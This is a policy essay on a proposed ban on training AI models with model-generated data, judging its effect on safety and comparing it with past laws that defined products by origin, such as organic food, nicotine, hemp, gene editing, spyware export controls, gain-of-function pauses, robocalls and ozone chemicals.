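### Whether a ban would help on balance

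A supporter of the ban could accept that these substitutes are worse and still argue that it would make AI safer. On this view, a ban would slow capabilities more than alignment, and safety researchers would have longer to prepare for dangerous systems. In simple terms:

> time gained = delay to dangerous capabilities − delay to adequate safety methods

If a ban delays dangerous capabilities by 24 months and adequate safety methods by 18 months, researchers gain six months. If it delays the safety methods by 30 months, researchers lose six months, even though AI as a whole has slowed down.

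The argument's best-supported premise is that the ban would delay capabilities for a long time. The test clause would stop most current training methods, including reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts. Maier reports that K3.1 Pro received much more of this reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task. Developers could still make progress with better algorithms, more human data and better tools for existing models. If models trained under the clause kept improving at close to the current rate, the premise would be false.

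It is much less clear that alignment would lose less than capabilities would. Some useful alignment datasets, such as Anthropic's advice data, are small enough for people to write. But many safety methods depend on a model's own answers, or on attacks that people are slow to find, and human writing cannot fully replace these. Human labour would also become the main source of new capabilities, so safety teams would have to compete for it. AITraining.jobs already lists the same median pay, $90 an hour, for red-teaming and for work in mathematics and science.

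The ban would also harm safety before it did much to slow capabilities. The clause leaves existing models legal, so their abilities would remain available and could grow as people built better tools around them. But developers would immediately lose the ability to train those models on newly discovered attacks. Most of the delay to capabilities would come later, when stronger models would otherwise have been released.

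Finally, the delay has to apply to everyone who could build a dangerous system. If only the United States adopted the ban, Chinese developers could probably overtake American ones soon. K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Some Chinese developers might also take fewer precautions. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test, higher than the version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot was willing to release.

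An experiment could test whether the clause would set back alignment less than capabilities. A developer would take one pretrained model and continue training it twice with the same budget, once with current methods and once under the clause. It would then compare the second model with an earlier, equally capable version of the first, using safety tests that neither had trained for. If the model trained under the clause behaved worse, alignment would have suffered more than capabilities. If it behaved as well or better, the case for a ban would be considerably stronger.

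Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Until someone does, the argument is plausible if every major developer obeys the ban, but weak if only one country adopts it.

### Exempting safety work

Lawmakers could try to delay capabilities without harming safety by exempting alignment training from the ban. But the same training often improves both. Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT as alignment research, and the training did make the model more truthful. It also made a small model more useful to customers than one over 100 times its size. The contractors had instructions to prioritize helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when they evaluated the finished models. An inspector could cite these instructions to classify the project as either safety work or product development.

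OpenAI ran into a similar problem when it asked contractors to judge whether individual answers were potentially harmful. It dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answers. Abusive text, for instance, is harmful in a chatbot but useful for training a filter to recognise abuse. California's SB 27 would face the same problem in separating safety spending from other spending.

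Lawmakers could also base an exemption on something other than purpose. The table gives one cost and one loophole for each of four designs.

| What the exemption depends on | A legitimate use it would block | An evasion it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | General training in following instructions that also reduces invented facts | Adding model-written refusals to a set of coding solutions and calling it all safety data |
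| A licence | An unlicensed university team's urgent repair of an open model | Using a licensed safety project to improve a model's general abilities |
| Model size | Safety training for the largest models | Training a small model to specialise in hacking, using a large model's output |
| A research setting | Repairing a fault in a model that the public already uses | Having a research affiliate train a model, then moving its weights into a product |

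An exemption based on stated purpose would be the easiest to abuse. If the law required most examples to concern safety, a developer with 100,000 coding solutions could generate 100,001 refusals, add them to the dataset and give them almost no weight in training. A stricter test of the developer's real intentions would depend on internal messages and testimony, and an honest developer who wanted a model to be both safe and useful might fail it.

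Exempting models below a size limit is easier to apply and would protect much useful work, including many filters and reward models. O'Brien and colleagues' models each took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token. That is thousands of times fewer than for the frontier models that recent laws cover. But O'Brien and colleagues also call for tests on larger models, because a result at one size may not hold at another. The exemption would also exclude the models that most need alignment training.

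A drafter could instead limit the size of the training run. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3, so even a low limit might allow a good deal of alignment training on a large model. A developer could get around the limit by dividing one long run into many short ones, unless the law applied the limit to their total. In that case, a model that needed repeated safety repairs would eventually reach the limit.

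An exemption for research would have to define who counts as a researcher. Shi and colleagues trained small add-ons on a model's own answers to estimate whether the model was correct, and the test clause forbids training on such answers. They worked through a mentorship programme and no ethics board reviewed the study, so an exemption that required ethics review would exclude them. Requiring review has some merit, since the team acknowledges that it gave participants no explicit consent procedure or content warnings. Without any conditions, a company could claim that almost any training it did was research. Even a well-drafted exemption would let people discover safety methods that nobody could then use in a product.

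A licence is probably the best of the four, because an agency can inspect a project, attach conditions and withdraw permission. An official could read a large sample of a 3-million-token dataset before approving it. OpenAI's GPT-Red would be harder to approve because it generates new attacks throughout training, so there is no finished dataset to read beforehand. The agency would have to license the process and test the model before and after training to check that it had become safer without gaining dangerous abilities. If the agency could do this reliably, it could apply the same tests to any training run, whether people or AI wrote the data.

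## Past laws that defined a product by how it was made

A ban on synthetic training data would have to define the data by how it was made rather than by what it is or does. Lawmakers have used such definitions for organic food, nicotine, hemp and gene-edited crops. In each case, officials and courts had to apply the wording to products that fitted it badly, and lawmakers later changed the law.

### Organic food

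The U.S. Code's *Organic Foods Production Act of 1990* bars farmers from selling food as organic if they grew it with synthetic chemicals, unless an exception applies. It defines a synthetic substance as one "formulated or manufactured by a chemical process". The definition also covers natural substances that have been extracted and chemically changed, but not those "created by naturally occurring biological processes". Acetic acid is therefore natural when bacteria make it from alcohol, as they do in vinegar, but synthetic when a factory makes the same molecule from methanol.

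It isn't always clear what counts as a chemical change. Beyond Pesticides' *Classification of Definition of synthetic Substance* (2009), an excerpt from a working group's discussion paper, counts changes in the shape of proteins. Taken literally, that would make a boiled egg synthetic, because boiling changes the shape of its proteins. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) did not issue final guidance on classifying substances until 2016, 26 years after the act.

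Congress supplemented the definition with exceptions. The act forbids natural poisons such as arsenic and allows some synthetics through a National List. The First Circuit's *Harvey v. Veneman* (2005) sets out the conditions for allowing a synthetic. The substance must not harm health or the environment, it must be necessary because no wholly natural substitute is available, and its use must be consistent with organic farming.

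The National Organic Standards Board proposes what goes on the list. USDA's *Sunset Review & Renewal Process* (2014) describes the board as a citizen advisory committee. The agriculture secretary makes the final decision after public comment but can't add a synthetic substance that the board did not propose, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law. Under the sunset clause in the U.S. Code, an entry lapses unless the board reviews it within five years and the secretary renews it.

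Arthur Harvey, an organic blueberry grower and inspector, sued the secretary of agriculture in 2002 because USDA's rules allowed 38 synthetic substances in processed organic food. These included baking powder and ethylene, a gas that controls ripening, according to Supermarket News. The Organic Foods Production Act said that food processors must not "add any synthetic ingredient during the processing". It let the National List exempt synthetics used in farming, but for processing it allowed exemptions only for nonsynthetic substances. In January 2005 the First Circuit found this wording clear and ruled that the secretary had exceeded her authority. The decision threatened the organic labels on most processed organic food.

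Congress amended the act that November, inserting the words "not appearing on the National List" after "synthetic ingredient" and deleting the clause that had limited processors to nonsynthetic substances. Harvey argued that the new words covered only ingredients and not processing aids, which manufacturers use but mostly remove before sale. In *Harvey v. Johanns* (2007), the First Circuit called this argument "too clever by half" and let USDA's rules stand.

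The organic definition has mostly worked. People who buy organic food care about how farmers produce it, so a definition based on production suits the law's purpose. The list lets officials make exceptions without rewriting the definition. If there is a mistake, the farmer usually loses only the organic label and can still sell the crop as ordinary food.

The act also allows up to 5% of an organic product's weight to come from nonorganic ingredients if they are on the list. The test clause has no such allowance, because it covers data that a model generated even "in part".

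Certifiers occasionally test for residues, but the system depends heavily on records. Every certified farm must follow a written plan and pass an annual inspection, and livestock farmers must keep a "detailed, verifiable audit trail" for each animal or flock.

### Nicotine

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate tobacco products. The Act defined these as products "made or derived from tobacco" for human consumption. At the time, nearly all the nicotine on sale came from tobacco leaves, so the definition covered almost everything Congress was worried about. The FDA extended its rules to e-cigarettes in 2016 and required manufacturers to get its authorisation.

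Chemists can also make nicotine without tobacco. Puff Bar, a disposable e-cigarette brand, stopped its US sales in 2020 under pressure from the FDA, then returned in early 2021 with synthetic nicotine. The company argued that its product no longer came from tobacco and so fell outside the tobacco law. That year's National Youth Tobacco Survey found that Puff Bar was the most popular brand among high-school students who used e-cigarettes. The FDA might have treated the product as an unapproved drug, since it affects how the body functions, but that case would have been harder to make than one under the tobacco law.

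In March 2022 Congress added the words "or containing nicotine from any source" to the definition of a tobacco product, which made the origin of the nicotine irrelevant. The change took effect a month later, and manufacturers of synthetic nicotine products had until mid-May to apply for authorisation.

The amended definition depends on the meaning of "nicotine", which the law identifies by its chemical name and formula, C₁₀H₁₄N₂. Some sellers then turned to 6-methylnicotine (C₁₁H₁₆N₂), a closely related chemical that acts on the same brain receptors. Charlie's Holdings, a California company, put it in a disposable e-cigarette called Spree Bar and said the product did not need authorisation as a tobacco product. California responded in 2024 by including nicotine analogues in its own definition of nicotine.

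The 2009 definition failed because it covered nicotine only if it came from tobacco, and another source later became affordable. The 2022 wording covered nicotine from any source, but not a different molecule with a similar effect, such as 6-methylnicotine. A definition based on effect would cover 6-methylnicotine, but it might also cover varenicline, a medicine that helps people stop smoking by acting on some of the same receptors. Lawmakers would have to exempt such medicines, and officials would have to test how each new chemical affects people.

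### Hemp

Hemp and marijuana are the same species, and US law distinguishes them by their chemistry. The 2018 Farm Bill legalised the cannabis plant and its "derivatives, extracts, cannabinoids, isomers" if they contained no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC by dry weight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026). Delta-9 THC is the main intoxicating compound in cannabis. Origin was therefore only part of the definition, since a product had to come from the plant and also stay within the THC limit.

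That test worked better for crops than for sweets. A leaf with 0.3% THC has too little to intoxicate anyone, but at the same concentration a gummy with a dry weight of 4 grams can legally contain 12 milligrams, more than many commercial THC drinks.

The test also did not cover any other form of THC. Delta-8 THC is intoxicating, but the plant makes very little of it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Federal Definition of Hemp* (2025), producers can also synthesise it from other cannabinoids. CBD, which is not intoxicating and is plentiful in hemp, is one suitable starting material. The resulting market was large. One company said its delta-8 brand, Cake, had earned $60 million in nine months, according to Hinkson (2023) in *AK Futures, LLC v. Boyd Street Distro, LLC*.

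That company, AK Futures, sued a distributor for selling counterfeit Cake products. The distributor argued that the brand had no trademark to protect because delta-8 was illegal, citing the Drug Enforcement Administration's position on synthetic THC. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with AK Futures. Thompson Hine's *U.S. Court of Appeals Weighs in on Hemp-Derived Delta-8 THC Classification* quotes the court's finding that the definition "precludes a distinction based on manufacturing method". According to the ABA Journal, the judges added that if Congress had accidentally created a loophole, it was "for Congress to fix its mistake".

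The Congressional Research Service reports that a second appeals court went further, accepting THCO as legal hemp even though the compound does not occur in the cannabis plant.

Congress changed the definition of hemp in November 2025, nearly seven years after the Farm Bill. The 0.3% limit now applies to total THC, including THCA, which turns into THC when heated. A finished product may contain no more than 0.4 milligrams of THC and similar compounds per container. Congress also excluded products containing cannabinoids that the plant can't produce, or that it can produce but that were "synthesized or manufactured outside the plant". Mondaq's *Congress Moves to Redefine Hemp* says the definition now depends on how producers made the hemp as well as what it contains.

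Most of the law's effect comes from the limit per container. A gummy with 5 milligrams of THC has more than 12 times the limit, whether the THC came from a plant or a laboratory. The rules based on origin mainly exclude products that would otherwise be legal. CBN, for example, is a cannabinoid that companies sell as a sleep aid and often make by converting CBD. Unless officials decide that CBN acts like THC, a bottle of CBN from the plant can remain legal, while an otherwise identical bottle of CBN made from CBD can't.

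An inspector may also struggle to apply those exclusions. An inspector who finds a large amount of delta-8 can be almost certain that it came from conversion, because the plant makes so little, but that inference is much weaker for a compound that hemp produces in quantity. The law required the FDA to publish a list of the cannabinoids that the plant can produce by February 2026. The Congressional Research Service found that the agency still had not published it as of 28 September.

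NORML's *Federal Ban on Non-Organic Hemp Cannabinoids Takes Effect* (2026) reports that the ban on cannabinoids the cannabis plant can't produce took effect on 12 November 2026. Congress had postponed most of the other changes, including the limit per container, to 11 December. Products outside the new definition of hemp may count as controlled substances, and people who possess them could face criminal penalties even in states that allow their sale.

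The dispute was still going on in early December. *THC ban takes effect in days* (Reed, 2026) quotes an industry group's estimate that the change would remove 95% of hemp cannabinoid products from the market and eliminate more than 200,000 jobs. Supporters said it would stop petrol stations from selling intoxicating sweets with fewer safeguards than licensed marijuana shops have. A bipartisan bill would raise the THC limit for hemp to 1% but require a minimum age of 21, child-resistant packaging and testing by outside laboratories.

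The 2018 definition of hemp failed mainly because it limited only one molecule, delta-9 THC. It would have failed less badly if Congress had excluded converted cannabinoids from the start, so a rule about origin can help as a second barrier. But the new limit on total THC addresses intoxication more directly.

### Gene-edited crops

European law has regulated genetically modified organisms (GMOs) according to the breeding technique used. Directive 2001/18 defines a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally" by mating or natural recombination. It exempts mutagenesis, which changes a plant's own DNA without adding DNA from elsewhere. Since well before the directive, breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause many random mutations at once, then kept the useful plants.

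Gene editing can make one chosen change instead. A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, argued that the exemption should not cover the newer techniques, and in July 2018 the European Court of Justice agreed (case C-528/16). It held that the exemption applies only to conventionally used techniques with a long safety record. A plant with a single deliberate change therefore had to go through the full GMO procedure that a plant with thousands of random mutations could skip.

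The ruling is more reasonable than this comparison suggests. The judges reasoned that the new techniques might carry risks like those of inserting foreign genes, and that breeders could use them to produce altered varieties much faster than before. Past experience with a technique is some evidence about its safety, and nobody had decades of experience with gene editing. But experience with a technique as a whole provides little evidence about the safety of any particular plant.

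Canada regulates plants with novel traits, whichever technique produced them. A new variety needs a safety assessment if it has a trait that is "not substantially equivalent" to those of existing varieties in its use and safety. Canadian regulators have therefore assessed some herbicide-tolerant canola that the European directive would exempt because breeders made it by using chemicals to cause mutations. The disadvantage is that someone has to judge which traits are novel. The Canadian government published new guidance in 2022 and 2023 to make that judgment more predictable for gene-edited crops.

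The European definition also proved hard to enforce. The US company Cibus sells a herbicide-tolerant canola that differs from ordinary canola by one letter of DNA at the relevant place. In 2020, researchers funded by Greenpeace and other groups published a test for it, which they presented as the first for a gene-edited crop. Germany's food safety authority replied that the test could detect the changed letter but not show how it had arisen. Cibus said the change had appeared by chance while the plant's cells were growing in a dish, not because of its editing tool. If so, the canola might not have been a GMO under European law, even though gene editing could have produced an identical plant.

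The European Union has since moved partway towards the Canadian approach. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes Regulation 2026/1388, which the Parliament and the Council adopted on 17 June 2026. It covers plants from new genomic techniques (NGTs), the EU's term for gene editing and similar methods. The first category, NGT-1, is for plants with a limited number and type of changes, all of which conventional breeding could have produced. Once officials verify this, the plants count as conventional for most purposes. Plants with more extensive changes fall into NGT-2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

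The European Parliament describes the reform as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetics rather than by how breeders made them, as reported in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The shift is incomplete. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides can't enter NGT-1, however small the change, although breeders can produce the same trait with radiation or chemicals and keep the old exemption. Regnault-Roger and colleagues also list organic production among the reform's limitations, and note that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms have no comparable procedure. The new rules will apply from 2028, about ten years after the court's ruling.

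Opponents object that the reform leaves people unable to avoid the technology. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports the complaint that the Parliament failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The loss of choice is the best argument for defining a product by technique, since people can reasonably care how a breeder made a plant even if it is safe, as buyers of organic food do. But the old definition failed as a measure of risk, because it could treat two genetically identical plants differently.

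### What carries over to synthetic data

Chemicals often carry physical evidence of their source, which gives their regulators an advantage that regulators of training data would lack. For example, living plants absorb radioactive carbon-14 from the air, while the carbon-14 in petroleum decayed long ago. A laboratory can therefore determine whether nicotine was extracted from tobacco or made from petroleum products.

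| Product | What a test can show | What a test may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Organic crop | Residues of a synthetic pesticide | A synthetic fertiliser that the plant has absorbed |
| Nicotine | Whether its carbon came from petroleum or recent plants | Synthetic nicotine made from plant-based chemicals |
| Delta-8 THC | The amount, and sometimes by-products of conversion | The source of a small, highly purified sample |
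| Gene-edited crop | A known change in its DNA | Which technique caused a small change |
| Text | A watermark, if a developer added one | Whether a person or a model chose the words |

Text is most like the canola with one changed DNA letter, because a person and a model can write the same sentence, and nothing in it shows which of them wrote it. The number lists in the subliminal learning experiments did carry a trace of their source, but a reader could not see it.

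When lawmakers found that origin was a poor basis for regulating nicotine and hemp, they could regulate the substance instead by naming a molecule or setting a limit in milligrams. A training example has no equivalent measurement because its effect depends on how a developer uses it, as with the abusive text mentioned earlier.

The record-keeping used for organic food would suit a ban on synthetic data better. A developer that orders a million conversations from a model has prompts, computing logs and perhaps invoices, which an inspector could examine much as a certifier examines a farm's records. This would work for the narrower ban suggested earlier, on text that a developer has a model write for training, but not for pages from the open web, whose writers kept no such records. A developer could also delete the evidence, leaving nothing like the chemical residue that might later expose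 a farmer.

A developer could also look for data that serves the same purpose but falls just outside the ban's wording, as 6-methylnicotine did with nicotine laws. For example, a model could write an ordinary program that assembles a million practice problems from templates. The developer could then say that the program generated the data and is not an AI model. If lawmakers extended the ban to everything a model had helped to make, it would cover the output of most new software, because AI now writes so much code.

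A National List for training data is the most attractive idea to borrow. Lawmakers could forbid model-generated data by default and let an expert board approve exceptions, such as answers that a model has revised according to written principles. The board would have to approve the content as well as the method, because a training method's effect depends on the content, whereas baking powder does the same thing in every bakery. Otherwise, a developer could use the approved method with principles about writing faster code or more persuasive advertisements. Approving content would make the list resemble the licences discussed earlier. Reviews every five years would also be far too slow, because Anthropic's advice data and OpenAI's GPT-Red both appeared in 2026.

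A delay in fixing the law would also have different effects. After Harvey won, the final judgment gave USDA a year to write new rules, and Congress acted before the year was over. The gaps in the nicotine and hemp laws lasted longer, but those laws allowed too much, so companies kept selling in the meantime. The test clause would instead ban too much, and any safety training it stopped by mistake would stay illegal until lawmakers changed the wording.

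## Past rules that named a technique, a device or a list

Export controls on hacking tools and a funding pause on virus research accidentally stopped protective work, as the test clause probably would. A 1991 law on telephone calls had a different problem, because it named a device that callers later stopped using. The treaty that protects the ozone layer has worked much better. It has a list of chemicals and a procedure for changing that list.

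### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and sensitive civilian technologies need an export licence, and then write those controls into their own laws. After the Arab Spring, campaigners objected that Western companies had supplied spyware to governments that used it to abuse human rights. The members responded in 2013 with the first international attempt to regulate commercial spyware directly (Korzak, 2025, *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*).

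The 2013 Wassenaar controls covered the systems that create, operate, deliver or communicate with "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) gives the agreed definition. Intrusion software avoids detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or defeats a device's protective measures. It must also take or alter data, or change a program's "standard execution path" so that it runs instructions from outside.

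Spyware fits this definition, but so do many tools that defenders need. Suppose a hospital pays a security firm to find out whether a criminal could steal its patient records. In this exercise, called penetration testing, the firm may use software that evades the hospital's antivirus program and runs the firm's commands. A spy could use the same software without the hospital's consent, and the definition applies with or without consent.

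Part of the definition was also impossible to measure. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, pointed out that a program's only "standard" path is the one its programmers intended, and that in general nobody can work out their intentions from the code. A security patch also changes a program's path by adding instructions from outside. In Bratus's view, the condition about defeating protective measures did little to narrow the definition, because defenders routinely have to get around such measures too, for example when ransomware uses them to hinder recovery. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, had already warned of harm to security research and suggested other wording.

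In May 2015, seven months after that warning, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to adopt the control almost unchanged. It said the rule would cover penetration-testing products and proprietary research on software vulnerabilities. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for anything that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It expected to soften the rule's effect by issuing broad licences, but admitted that it didn't know what that effect would be and asked companies to describe it.

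The US proposal drew almost 300 comments. Martin and Willis (2015) of Google wrote that the company might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers in different countries discuss vulnerabilities in emails, bug trackers and sometimes in person. They asked for a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to the manufacturer so that it can be fixed. According to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a contest in Japan where researchers demonstrate new flaws, after reportedly spending more than $1 million studying the rules. The US proposal never took effect, so in this case other Wassenaar members' controls, and confusion about them, were enough to stop defensive work.

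Some of the trouble came from American drafting. The European Union adopted the 2013 control fairly quickly and with much less controversy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted that the British version did not affect vulnerability reporting, whereas the US proposal could be read to include it. How officials explain and apply a definition can therefore matter as much as its wording. But under Wassenaar each government chose its own interpretation, and a company that faces penalties can't count on a lenient one.

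The United States dropped the proposal and renegotiated with the other members. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes the three changes that the members published in December 2017. The phrase "command and control" replaced the broader wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software. A new note exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it) or "cyber incident response" (sharing information about an attack with those responsible for resolving it). Another note exempted basic software updates.

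The US rule that followed in October 2021 added a licence exception that covers most destinations, with limits for certain government customers and countries. An exporter can't use it after learning that someone will break into a system without its owner's authorisation, so the hospital's consent now counts. The bureau expected about 170 additional licence applications a year from all US exporters, whereas Google alone had feared thousands. However, DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls the exception "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow set of exports. SIPRI's *Export controls and spyware* (2025), from a Stockholm peace research institute, adds that the 2017 notes never explicitly excluded penetration-testing tools, and that some governments appear to apply the control to advanced ones.

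The repair took about eight years. The control has also had limited reach over spyware. SIPRI counted 43 spyware makers in 18 countries, more than half of them in India, Israel and Italy. Israel is not a member of Wassenaar, and Korzak reports that its controls on intrusion software are less strict. Companies can also move to a country with weaker rules or sell products just below the listed technical standards. By 2026 about 100 countries had bought commercial hacking capabilities, according to a British intelligence estimate cited by Panagiotopoulos (2026). These figures don't prove that the control failed, because nobody knows how many sales it prevented, and very few governments publish detailed licence data.

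Automated red-teaming is the closest equivalent in AI, since developers have a model write attacks in order to train defences. But copying the 2017 exemption into the test clause would not help them much, because it would protect someone who reports an attack to the developer, which the clause already allows, but not the developer who then trains on it. The 2021 test of authorisation would not transfer well either. In computer intrusion, the owner's consent separates a test from a crime. When a developer trains its own model on text from its own model, everyone involved has consented, so consent would not distinguish training that makes the model safer from training that makes it better at hacking.

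### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism a new or stronger ability. Virologists do this to learn, for example, which mutations would let a bird flu virus spread between people. Supporters want to identify such strains before they appear in nature, to help prevent a pandemic. Critics fear that a laboratory strain will escape and cause one.

In 2014, accidents with anthrax and a dangerous flu virus at federal laboratories strengthened the critics' case. That October the White House paused new federal funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, a coronavirus that had recently emerged in the Middle East. The pause applied if researchers could "reasonably" anticipate that an experiment would make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. The government stopped existing contract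 work of this kind and asked scientists with grants to stop voluntarily.

Unlike the control on intrusion software, this wording described a result rather than a technique, but it also stopped protective work. Drug and vaccine developers need a small animal that becomes ill with MERS, and ordinary mice don't, so researchers were adapting the virus to infect them. The virologist Ralph Baric told NPR, as WFDD reports, that this probably made the virus more dangerous to mice. Because mice are mammals, the work met the definition, even though it might have made the virus safer for people. Imperiale and Casadevall noted in *Vagueness and Costs of the Pause on Gain-of-Function (GOF) Experiments on Pathogens* that human viruses often become less virulent as they adapt to another species.

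The pause also affected surveillance. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, told a federal advisory board that the order to stop work covered projects that monitored circulating flu viruses, according to KPBS's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). In November, after the letters had gone out, the U.S. Government (2014) clarified that surveillance should continue unless it involved making a natural virus more dangerous. Some of the paused research also contributed to surveillance and vaccines. Imperiale and Casadevall cite mutations found through gain-of-function experiments that helped specialists interpret field samples and choose strains for flu vaccines.

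Imperiale and Casadevall also objected to the phrase "reasonably anticipated". Viruses like influenza copy themselves so inaccurately that nearly every new copy has about one mutation. A cautious scientist could anticipate that some of these mutations would make the virus more dangerous, and so stop growing it altogether. They wanted officials to consider an experiment's purpose. They also worried that students would leave the field and not return.

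The National Institutes of Health (NIH) first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover, and the final number was 21. NIH director Francis Collins said that 10 of them later received funding through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Officials could grant an exemption if the work was urgently needed for public health or national security. Officials therefore judged almost half the paused projects worth continuing, though some may have been both useful and risky. The review was supposed to take a year but took more than three.

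The framework that replaced the pause in December 2017 was more precise. It applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning modified organisms likely to spread widely among people and cause serious disease, so a virus adapted only to mice would not normally qualify. It explicitly excluded surveillance and the development of vaccine strains. An expert panel reviewed any proposal that met the definition, and the researchers had to show that no safer method could answer the question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had supported the pause, called the framework a small step forward but thought such a review should reject the most dangerous experiments. The framework also kept the troublesome phrase "reasonably anticipated", which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2023 that health officials define.

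President Trump reopened the question with an executive order in May 2025, after years of argument over whether a laboratory accident had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House science office wrote a new policy. It covers research on any infectious agent or toxin, not just three viruses, if the research could have "significant societal consequences" and seeks or achieves one of seven results. One of these results is a change in which species the agent can infect, so whether the order covers mouse models depends on the vaguer condition about consequences. By July the NIH had told researchers to suspend dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The science office missed its early September 2025 deadline for the new policy.

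The 2014 pause was still easier to defend than it may appear. It applied to a small number of experiments, allowed exemptions from the first day, and withheld funding rather than threatening scientists with prison. It also gave the government time to write a better rule. No one knows whether it prevented an accident. The exemptions worked partly because officials had only 21 projects to consider. A ban on training with model-generated data would apply to most large training runs in the country, including many whose data changes from week to week, and an agency could not review them all as officials reviewed those 21 projects.

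### Telephone calls

Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991 to limit automated calls. The law has separate restrictions on "autodialers" and on calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and one has held up much better than the other.

The law defines an autodialer as equipment that can "store or produce" telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. Telemarketers used such machines when the law was passed. Random dialling could reach hospital emergency lines, and sequential dialling could tie up every line in an office. Later, companies found it more useful to call lists of customers or likely buyers. A computer could dial thousands of people on a list without generating any numbers.

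The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to keep the definition current. In 2003 it decided that predictive dialers, which call numbers from a list and time the calls for when staff will be free, could count as autodialers. A federal appeals court rejected the FCC's broad approach in 2018, partly because it could have covered every smartphone.

The Supreme Court settled the matter in 2021, in Facebook v. Duguid. Facebook had repeatedly texted Noah Duguid to warn of logins to an account he had never had. It sent the texts automatically, but to stored numbers. The court ruled unanimously for Facebook because its equipment did not use a random or sequential number generator. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that Duguid's reading of the law would "take a chainsaw to these nuanced problems". It would have made almost any modern phone an autodialer, and a caller can owe $500 or more for each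 unlawful call.

This was a reasonable reading of the law, but it left the definition, which Congress had not updated in 30 years, with little to regulate. The definition was easy to apply because it depended on whether a machine had a number generator, which anyone could check. It became obsolete for the same reason, since a caller could avoid the law by buying a machine without one.

The phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" lasted better. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The FCC ruled unanimously the next month that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the 1991 law, so Congress did not have to pass a new one. Callers therefore generally need consent to use an AI-generated voice, except in an emergency. The Supreme Court decided in 2025 that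 trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the law, but the ordinary meaning of "artificial" supports the ruling.

"Artificial" defines a voice by its origin, and that definition survived a major change in technology. It suits the harm because a machine can call a whole state in an afternoon, while a live caller can speak to only one person at a time. The absence of a live caller matters even if the listener can't detect it. The phrase also covered some harmless calls. In August 2024 the FCC proposed exempting people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to talk on the phone. That exemption is much easier to write than one for safety training because the group is small and easy to describe.

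"Generated by an AI model" is a general phrase like "artificial voice", so it would probably continue to cover new kinds of model, whereas a ban that named RLHF or a particular algorithm would soon be out of date. But "artificial voice" works in the telephone law because Congress applied it to one activity, calling people without their consent, while the test clause applies "generated by an AI model" to all training.

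### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The treaty doesn't define an ozone-destroying substance in general terms. Its first list named eight chemicals: five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Each has a number for its ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage from one tonne with the damage from a tonne of CFC-11. Countries have to keep their weighted consumption of each group below a limit:

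> consumption = sum over chemicals of (production + imports − exports) × ozone-depleting potential

Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12, which has an ozone-depleting potential of 1, and exports 200 tonnes. It also makes and uses 500 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a potential of 0.8. Its consumption is 800 + 400, or 1,200 weighted tonnes. If its limit is 1,100, it can cut either chemical, so manufacturers can choose whichever is easier to replace.

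The original treaty required only a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence of damage grew, its members agreed in 1990 to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. They could do this quickly because the treaty lets them change the limits for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment", which binds every member without a new ratification. If members can't reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries. Adding a chemical requires an "amendment", which binds only the countries that ratify it.

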